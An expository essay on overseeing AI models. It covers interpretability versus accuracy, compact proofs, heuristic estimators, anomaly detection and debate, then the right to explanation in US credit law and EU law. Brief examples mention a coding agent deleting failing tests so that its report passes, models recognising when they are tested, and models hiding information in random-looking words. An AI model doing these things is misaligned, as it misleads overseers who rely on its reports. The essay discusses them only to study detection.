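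AsymMirai's AUC is also 0.05 lower than that of Mirai, the network it simplifies. Mirai's advantage may come from faint signs of risk throughout the breast tissue. If so, the simpler model would wrongly rank five more of every 100 pairs of women, and some cancers would probably go unnoticed for longer. The advantage could also come from traces of the scanner or the hospital, and we cannot tell which from the two AUCs alone.

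An overseer can compare the two models where the suspected shortcut no longer works, as Jabbour and colleagues did with age. The restricted model did much better there, so the restriction had removed something harmful. If a restricted model is still worse at several new hospitals, the signal it lost is probably real. The overseer then has to either accept more errors to get a model people can inspect, or use the more accurate model and rely on tests of its results.

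Rudin proposes a rule against using a black box in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Under this rule, a hospital would use the transparent model in the heart-attack case but could still use Mirai. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to also report how accurate interpretable methods are. This would be useful in both cases, because a hospital would know before choosing how much accuracy it would give up by using an interpretable model.

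## Explanations checked by machines instead of read by people

A model has to be simple enough for people to inspect, which may make it less accurate. Another option is to let the explanation be as long as necessary and have a computer check it. The person responsible for the model then needs to read only the result, such as "this model is right on at least 95 per cent of inputs". Limits on explanation length then matter much less, but the explanation has to be in a form that a machine can check, and someone has to choose what the machine checks for.

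### From an explanation to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained 151 one-layer models to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of lists.

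The researchers first worked out how the models pick the largest number in a list. A model gives each number a weight, called attention, and copies each number to the output in proportion to its weight. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the list 5, 20, 41, 40, about 77 per cent of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the model outputs 41.

To turn this account into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote calculations $C$ that take a model's weights and return a number, and proved for each that

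$$C(M)\le \text{accuracy of } M$$

for every model $M$ of this design. People have to check that theorem only once. A computer then runs the calculation on each of the 151 models, and the record of the run completes the proof.

The simplest calculation tries all $64^4$ lists, or about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the model, and lists of ten numbers instead of four would bring the total to more than $10^{18}$. A shorter calculation checks only lists with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that a model is right on a list if it is right on all the simpler lists that keep the same largest and last numbers and add at most one other number from the original. The shortest calculations also replace parts of the model with a simplified description, such as one in which attention depends only on a number's size, and use the worst case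 for everything the description leaves out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Simplified description | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Simplified description, cruder worst case | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

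The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses less than five points of accuracy. The third reduces the arithmetic by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. The last two differ in how they bound a sum of two terms that depend on the same number. The cruder version takes the worst case of each term separately, even when the two worst cases can't occur together. One variant's bound was so loose that it guaranteed a right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists.

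Among proofs of the same length, models that fitted the simplified description more closely tended to have better bounds. A bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any account of a model's mechanism. An explanation that only sounds right gets no credit, because it doesn't help to shorten the proof or raise the bound. The relationship was loose, though, with closeness of fit accounting for 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds in the clearest case.

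The main obstacle is the part of the model that nobody can explain. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01 points, and the right answer leads by 5 points. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically total about 1 point, too little to change the answer. But a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which makes 100 points. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified three of the model's weight matrices separately. Each simplification introduced a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the resulting bound was useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. That is a problem for decisions like the flagged scan, which depend entirely on small effects.

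For these toy models, an ordinary test gives a tighter bound on accuracy than the short proofs do. A run on 10,000 random lists would produce about eight mistakes, which would imply with 95 per cent confidence that the accuracy is above 99.8 per cent. A proof is certain and could in principle rule out failures too rare to turn up in a test, but a proven accuracy bound of 95 per cent is far too loose to do so.

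Gross and colleagues left out MLP layers, which contain the neurons that Goodfire studied. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the method to these layers. It gives a formal proof of how one works in a model that does clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2, though this model is still far simpler than a language model. Earlier researchers had described the layer's contribution but not how the layer computes it.

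### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could give up worst-case guarantees in future work and study what the unexplained parts typically do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been working on this idea for several years. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose *heuristic arguments*, which produce estimates that can be revised. These arguments start by treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the 10,000 small effects, this gives an estimate of about 1 point instead of 100.

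Suppose a model causes a disaster only if three things happen at once, each with a chance of one in a million. If they are independent, the chance of a disaster is $10^{-18}$. If someone then shows that the second happens half the time when the first does, the estimate rises 500,000-fold to $5\times10^{-13}$. A valid proof would never need such a correction. But testing could not have produced either number, because even at the higher rate it would take about two trillion trials to see one disaster.

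People don't need to be able to read the argument behind an estimate like this. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests using heuristic arguments for network properties that have no short explanation a person could understand. The argument could be as long as the network itself if an algorithm can turn it into an estimate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants these estimates to be *mechanistic*, meaning that they never assume unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. If a model behaves well on 100 random inputs, a tester concludes that it probably behaves well on most others. A mechanistic estimator counts only the 100 good results and has to work out the rest from the model's weights. This would help with models that recognize when they are being tested. However, one of ARC's researchers admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*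 that the organization has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

The best result so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026). In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, they estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The networks are MLPs, plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Their weights are random, and their inputs follow a normal distribution.

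The method uses the input distribution and the weights to calculate the distribution of activations in each layer in turn. It stores each distribution as a list of *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones describe how pairs of activations vary together, and the higher-order ones describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve. When the method uses cumulants up to order $K$ in a network $n$ units wide, its average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n^K$.

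In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than random sampling with the same amount of computing. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

The results on rare events matter more for oversight. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 random runs. With that much computing, sampling is worse than guessing "never" for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000.

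But a random network has learned nothing, so there is nothing in it to oversee. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. They think this may be because their guarantees hold only for random weights. In 2026, ARC and the platform AIcrowd also ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for better methods. The contest used only random networks, though its page describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the final phase were 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and submissions closed on 17 October.

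Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how hard trained networks are to understand. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but did not succeed.

ARC plans to build explanations of larger models during training, recording each piece of structure as it appears, because a finished model might be too scrambled to study. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, someone who had watched the training might still know what was in it. The ARC researcher describes much of this part of the plan as half-baked and says the organization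 does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

Reasoning about weights also can't show what real data look like, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. ARC accepts sampling for such facts. It argues that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped the outside world to fool them. That seems reasonable for homework questions, but less so for inputs from people trying to attack the model.

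### Flagging an unusual cause

An explanation of why a model usually does well might also reveal when it has done well for a different reason. Suppose a coding agent reports that a program passes all its tests. Usually this is because the agent fixed the program, but once it deleted the tests that failed. The two reports look the same, but *mechanistic anomaly detection* would flag the second because the usual explanation does not account for it. A probe would first need examples of deleted tests, whereas an anomaly detector would need only the explanation of the normal case.

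Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss some decisions made for the wrong reasons. If a network learned to find collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains, that is its normal mechanism, so the detector would not flag a diagnosis based on a drain. It might also flag harmless but unfamiliar inputs, such as the first X-rays from a new machine.

No one has yet built the kind of detector ARC has in mind. The ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot begin to say how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but they have mostly set the idea aside to work first on explaining why models do well.

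### Bounding what an explanation leaves out

When nobody can explain why small errors cancel, a proof has to assume the worst case. Physicists deal with a similar problem when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and density. They don't have to follow each molecule, because the details of individual molecules hardly affect the pressure. *Renormalisation*, a family of methods from physics, replaces a detailed description with coarser and coarser ones while tracking which details still matter. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose adapting these methods to neural networks.

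The property they want is *separation of scales*. If $c$ stands for the coarse features of a model's activity, $f$ and $f'$ for any two versions of the fine detail, and $X$ for the behaviour an overseer cares about, it can be written as

$$|X(c,f)-X(c,f')|\le\varepsilon$$

An overseer with such a bound could ignore the fine detail, however much there was. In the flagged scan, $c$ is the average brightness and $\varepsilon$ is zero, because rearranging the pixels never changes the score.

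Whether a bound exists depends on the coarse description. Under the parity rule with 10,001 votes, a description could record only which side won each group of votes. That loses the answer completely, because one changed vote can reverse the decision without changing the winner of any group. Recording whether each group has an odd or even number of yes votes preserves the answer. For neural networks, Greenspan and colleagues think that researchers still have to discover the right scale, and that it will probably combine several of the measures now in use.

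The paper is a research agenda and does not prove such a bound for any working model. Its authors expect to find the property first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and warn that even the coarse description may have a great many features. They also mention models that hide information in apparently random words, where the fine detail is what an overseer should worry about. Researchers can look for separation of scales by altering only the fine detail and measuring how much the behaviour changes. But this is another test on a sample, so it could miss the one alteration in a billion that does harm.

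### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

A second model can also check a long argument by searching it for mistakes. In a *debate*, model A answers a question by splitting it into smaller questions and answering each one. Model B picks an answer it thinks is wrong, and A has to split that question too. They repeat this until the question is small enough for a judge, possibly a person, to settle directly. With ten smaller questions at each split and six rounds, the full argument has a million final steps, but the judge checks only one. If A's original answer is wrong and every split is valid, there is a wrong answer at each level, and B wins by following the wrong answers down to the last step.

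This works only if B can find the wrong answers. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which A splits a question into smaller ones so that just one of the answers is wrong and neither model can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers as its example. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. B can quickly establish that the number is not prime, because standard tests don't need to find the factors. A then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but to find it B would have to factor the number, which is much harder than testing whether it is prime. B can only guess, and 999,999 times in a million the judge will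 check a true claim and side with A.

In *prover-estimator debate*, B gives a probability for each of A's statements and no longer has to find the flaw. A then has to challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low. B can give every range a one-in-a-million chance of containing the factor. These chances add up to one factor somewhere, so B can reject A's conclusion. To win, A would have to name a range whose probability is clearly wrong, but A can't locate the factor either. B's probabilities only have to be good enough that A cannot tell them from the truth. In the paper's idealized case, where each split has $q$ parts, if A hides the flaw in two rounds in a row, B's probability is off by at most $1/q^2$, or one in 10,000 with 100 parts.

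The guarantee assumes that a correct answer has some supporting argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the probabilities of its steps, a property called stability. It also assumes that B has computing power comparable to A's. Stability may fail for the decisions that are hardest to explain. The flagged scan scored 101 against a threshold of 100. If B underestimated every pixel's contribution by 1 per cent, the total would fall to 99.99 and the scan would no longer be flagged, although no single estimate was noticeably wrong. A could avoid this by arguing from average brightness, which the judge can measure exactly in one step. Debate may therefore work best when the models can find a shorter description, even one that the people overseeing them could never have found.

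### What people still have to understand

A proof guarantees only what its theorem states. Gross and colleagues proved accuracy on lists in which every number is equally likely, and someone who used the model on lists generated differently would need a new proof. Their theorems are about exact numbers, so they also had to account separately for a computer's rounding errors. A person relying on the result has to understand these conditions and trust the theorem and the program that runs the calculation, but does not need to know anything about the weights. A larger model would need a longer calculation, though the theorem might not have to grow with it.

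With a heuristic estimate, the person also has to accept that the estimate may be wrong, and know which connections the estimator has taken into account. The judge in a debate has to understand every split of a question into smaller ones on the branch the debaters followed, not just the last question. If the smaller answers could all be right while the larger one is wrong, debater B has no false statement to attack.

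The property to be proved is often the hardest part to specify. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but ARC would need a mathematical definition of a catastrophe, or of good behaviour, and its researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. A hospital has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because there is no formula for which X-rays show pneumonia. It would have to use radiologists' labels as the definition, and a proof could then show only that the model agrees with those labels, including the wrong ones.

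## Reasons owed to the people affected

A bank might prove that its credit model is right about 95 per cent of applicants, but someone the bank refuses still can't tell whether the model was right about her. Test records don't settle this either, because they describe groups. A probe's alarm concerns her own case, but it doesn't give her a reason she could dispute. Her file may list a debt she repaid years ago, but she has no reason to point this out unless she learns that her debts counted against her.

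Overseeing a model includes explaining its decisions to the people they affect, as well as checking whether it works. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that people cannot challenge an unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decision if they have no insight into it. Those who would judge models only by their outcomes could offer an applicant a second decision by a person instead of reasons. That would correct some mistakes, but neither the applicant nor the second decision-maker would know where to look for them.

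### Four reasons out of 500

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused her. It must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A thread on a bankers' forum, *Reg B adverse action*, quotes the rule that a lender can't simply write that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* says these notices are meant to make lending transparent and help protect applicants from discrimination.

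The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, explains what counts as a reason in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. Lenders can choose how many reasons to give, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Four is also about as many items as people can hold in mind, according to Cowan's review. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

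One method that the CFPB accepts for choosing the reasons compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. The lender then names the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose a model adds up 500 factors, those who just passed average exactly the pass mark, and a refused applicant is below their average on every factor:

| Factors | Shortfall in points | Share of total shortfall |
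|---|---|---|
| The four largest (2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4) | 6.8 | 12% |
| The other 496 (0.1 each) | 49.6 | 88% |
| All 500 | 56.4 | 100% |

A notice that lists the four largest shortfalls is accurate and seems to meet the standard, since each mattered more than any factor it omits. But if the applicant made up all four, she would still be 49.6 points below the pass mark. Someone with the same four shortfalls and average scores on everything else would miss by only 6.8 points and get an identical notice. The method ranks the factors but doesn't measure how much of the refusal the top ones account for.

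Broader wording can cover more of the shortfall. If 300 of the small factors measure how the applicant repays her credit cards, "card repayment record" accounts for 30 points, more than half of the shortfall. She would learn what kind of information hurt her, though not which entries to check.

The choice of comparison group also matters, because the CFPB also accepts comparisons with all applicants. Suppose she scores 10 on both income and length of residence. Applicants who just passed average 13 on income and 14 on residence, while all applicants average 16 and 12. Her largest shortfall is residence on the first comparison and income on the second. SHAP depends on its background data in the same way. Both CFPB methods also assume that each factor has its own score, which is not true of a model with interactions. A lender may use another method if its results are "substantially similar",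 but such a model has no factor scores to compare them with.

### What US regulators have said about complex models

In a 2022 circular on complex models, the CFPB rejected the excuse that a lender's technology is too complicated or opaque to understand, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders using AI that they could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the reasons listed there were not the specific and accurate reasons for the decision. It also warned against reasons so broad that they obscure the real ones, and "card repayment record" might have been such a reason.

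Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a new Circular 2026-03 with much the same message, but this may be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

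The withdrawals did not change the duty itself. They removed only the explicit warning to lenders whose models nobody can explain. The commentary was still in place in August 2026, and it contains no exception for such models.

Another change, the removal of the "effects test" from Regulation B, may matter more to applicants. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the removal among three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. Without the test, applicants can't rely on group results under Regulation B and have to depend more on the reasons in their notices. If a model discriminates through hundreds of small factors that each correlate slightly with race, four accurate reasons are unlikely to reveal it.

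### What European law asks for

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

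The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* adds that the information must enable her to express her view and contest the decision. If the company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

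The ruling requires an explanation to be both concise and true to what the company did. These requirements conflict for the 500-factor model, because a full list is too long and the top four reasons leave out 88 per cent of the shortfall. Rao's claim about regulation does not show that the ruling is impossible to follow, because the claim concerns explanations with negligible error, while the Court requires only enough information to contest a decision. But the press release gives no figure for how much an explanation may omit.

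The EU's AI Act adds a separate right. *Article 86* lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under Annex I instead, as a medical device, so a patient whose scan a model flagged would normally have no claim under Article 86.

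The European Commission's *Article 14* concerns the people who supervise a high-risk system. The system's design must let them interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the provider's duty to enable this awareness. Awareness may not be enough, since in Adebayo and colleagues' study a warning did not lead users of saliency maps to reject a faulty model.

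Shortly before most of the Act began to apply, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so the Article 86 right may have little practical effect until then.

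The European Union's AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its rules for them start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps using an unchanged model from 2026 might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under the Act, though the GDPR would still apply to its automated decisions.

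### Saying what would have changed the outcome

In its 2025 ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggests that a company could tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer searches for a changed input $x'$ that solves

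$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the actual input, $f$ the model, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ the size of the change. Raising $\lambda$ forces the model's output closer to $y'$. To make changes in different features comparable, Wachter and colleagues divide each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a typical person's distance from the median, and add up the results.

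Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual with a single run, which is far easier than checking a sufficient reason. Counterfactuals also correctly describe interactions that attributions can't, such as the fact that changing either input alone would raise the XOR model's output to 1.

A counterfactual can be short even when the full reasons are very long. If the 500-factor model adds a point for every extra $1,000 of income, the refused applicant would have got her loan with an extra $56,400 of income. That explanation is true and fits in one sentence, but few people could act on it. A short counterfactual may also not exist. If instead no single change could add more than 3 points, any counterfactual for her would include at least 19 changes.

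For applicants closer to the pass mark, there are too many counterfactuals. Suppose an applicant is 10 points short and could gain 5 points from any of 20 changes. Any two would be enough, which gives 190 counterfactuals of the same length. The lender can choose a pair that includes opening one of its own accounts. If one of the 20 factors is the applicant's postcode, which may stand in for race, 171 of the pairs don't mention it, and any of these would be a true explanation that gave her no reason to suspect her address had counted.

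Which change counts as smallest depends on how the lender measures size. Suppose an applicant would pass with $10,000 more income or $6,000 less debt, and the lender divides each change by that variable's median absolute deviation in a reference group. If the deviations are $20,000 for income and $8,000 for debt, the changes measure 0.5 and 0.75, so the lender tells her about income. In a group where incomes vary half as much and debts vary the same, the income change measures 1, so the lender tells her about debt instead.

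Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. A lender could also let applicants try changes of their own, so that someone who suspected her postcode had counted against her could test that, although the lender might worry that competitors would use this to copy its model. In either case the answers hold only if everything else stays the same. An applicant who changes jobs to raise her income also resets her time with her employer to zero, and the model may refuse her again.

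### Whether people explain themselves better

A loan officer could also give a refused applicant an incomplete or mistaken reason. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

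Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by drawing on common beliefs about why people choose things, without having observed what caused the choice. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who had only heard a situation described often gave the same explanations as the participants. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, such explanations are plausible but may not be faithful.

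Smith and Miller (1978) objected in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that participants who see only one version of an experiment can't make the comparisons researchers use to detect an influence. A shopper who sees the stockings in one order can't learn what she would have chosen in another. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, even if they are poor at explaining causes afterwards. An officer who remembers checking an applicant's income probably did check it, but she may not know whether the applicant's accent also affected her decision.

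Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) draw on this kind of evidence in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* They worry that critics demand more from algorithms than people can provide. When a judge or an official justifies a decision, we expect to hear what they believed and wanted to achieve, not what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithmic decisions should be explained at a similar level, and that some proposed rules for explainable AI require more than is useful.

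US credit law treats people and models almost alike. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender's reasons for denying credit must relate to the factors it scored if a scoring system made the decision, and to the factors the officer actually reviewed if a person did. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review. But the officer's reasons are harder to check, because the lender has a record of the model's calculation but only the officer's own account of the review.

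Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that some situations, such as some in automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Maclure (2021), in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason*, rejects the comparison between a single mind and a single network. Important human decisions are usually made within institutions, where colleagues question them, courts review them and officials have to defend them in public. An official who misunderstands her own motives still has to give reasons that survive this scrutiny. Maclure wants organizations that automate decisions to have a legal duty to explain and justify them, but thinks institutional solutions are often more trustworthy than technical ones.

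Zerilli and colleagues seem right that an applicant doesn't need an account of a network's weights, since nobody would give her an account of an officer's brain. But there are practical reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than an officer. If 1,000 officers each handle 1,000 applications, one officer's prejudice affects at most 1,000 people, while the same prejudice in a model that replaces them can affect a million. A model is also easier to check, because a lender can change the postcode in an application and run the model again, but can't make an officer forget an applicant and decide afresh.
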